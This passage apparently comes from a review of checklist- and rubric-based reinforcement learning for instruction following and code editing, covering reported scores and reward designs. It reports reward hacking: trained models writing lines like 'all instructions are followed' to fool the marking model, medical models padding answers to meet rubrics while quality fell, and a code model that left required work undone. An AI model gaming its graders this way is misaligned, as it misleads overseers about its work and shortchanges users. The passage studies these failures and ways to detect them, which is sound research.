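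Llama 4 Maverick was then trained on prompts with these checklists, with a reward of 1 for an answer that met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Its all-requirements rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The same vendor supplied the training prompts and the test, so outside tests are a better guide to whether the skill carried over. The score rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, which uses conversations, and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where there was little room to improve.

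The team also tried partial credit, with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. This scored 53.6% overall, worse than the all-or-nothing reward, but it did better on long conversations (64.4% against 56.4%). The case for the all-or-nothing reward is therefore less clear than the overall score suggests. The result for a mixture of the two rewards doesn't help settle this, because its published average doesn't match its scores in the three categories.

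Gaming also occurred here, with some answers including lines such as "all instructions are followed" that misled the marking model into passing them. He and colleagues added two criteria to every checklist, one against such self-praise and one against answers that stop mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

### When the checklist score rises and the answer gets worse

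Other groups have found gaming that is harder to remove. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical models that improved on criteria about what an answer covered but did worse on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. One reply to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for it. When two judge models compared answers without a checklist, one chose the untrained model's answer about two-thirds of the time and the other almost always did.

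A stronger checker doesn't fix this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a medical model trained with one showed the same split. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The checker applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist had no penalty for what had got worse. Rewarding only content encourages a model to add more of it, which turns partial answers into bloated ones. The councillor's ban on recommendations and 120-word limit would discourage that, but many users state no such limits.

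*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that a checker's random marking errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to exploit make progress stall or collapse. A stronger judge from another company can reveal this exploitation early by marking the same answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a judge every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger one rejects. If that share keeps growing, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's errors.

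### Training a model to change less

All of these methods reward a model for doing more of what the user asked. Zhong and colleagues trained one to avoid doing extra. After finding that a strict prompt didn't reliably stop Olmo3 7B from making unnecessary edits to code, they used GRPO with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = *R*(size) × *R*(tests)

The size score is 1 / (1 + 0.33 *D*ₘ/*D*ₕ), where *D*ₘ is how much code the model changed and *D*ₕ is how much the human developer changed for the same task. The test score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour.

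The edits shrank by about half or more. On code written by Qwen3.5, for example, their average size fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit any model made and 1 the largest. The share of edits that passed every test rose slightly, from 16.9% to 19.1%. In one task that needed a single new case in a function, the original model also created a new data type and broke the build, while the trained model added only the case. The trained model also made smaller edits in new projects and on code written by four other models, although all the training code came from Qwen3.5. The trial covered only one small model and one programming language, Rust.

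The trained model also left some necessary work undone. It made no change in 19.94% of its outputs, and it often failed to apply a new name throughout the code. One such task required replacing `LexError` with `Reject`, which the original model had done correctly.

The reward formula may explain part of this. A perfect edit the same size as the developer's scores about 0.75, but one that changes twice as many characters and lines scores only about 0.43. Doing nothing scores about 0.60 if the untouched code still builds and passes its old tests. In the test results, untouched code built only 19% to 37% of the time, so doing nothing usually scored less than that. But for a model that rarely gets an edit fully right, doing nothing could still score higher on average than trying. Giving no reward until at least one test of the new behaviour passes would remove the incentive to do nothing.
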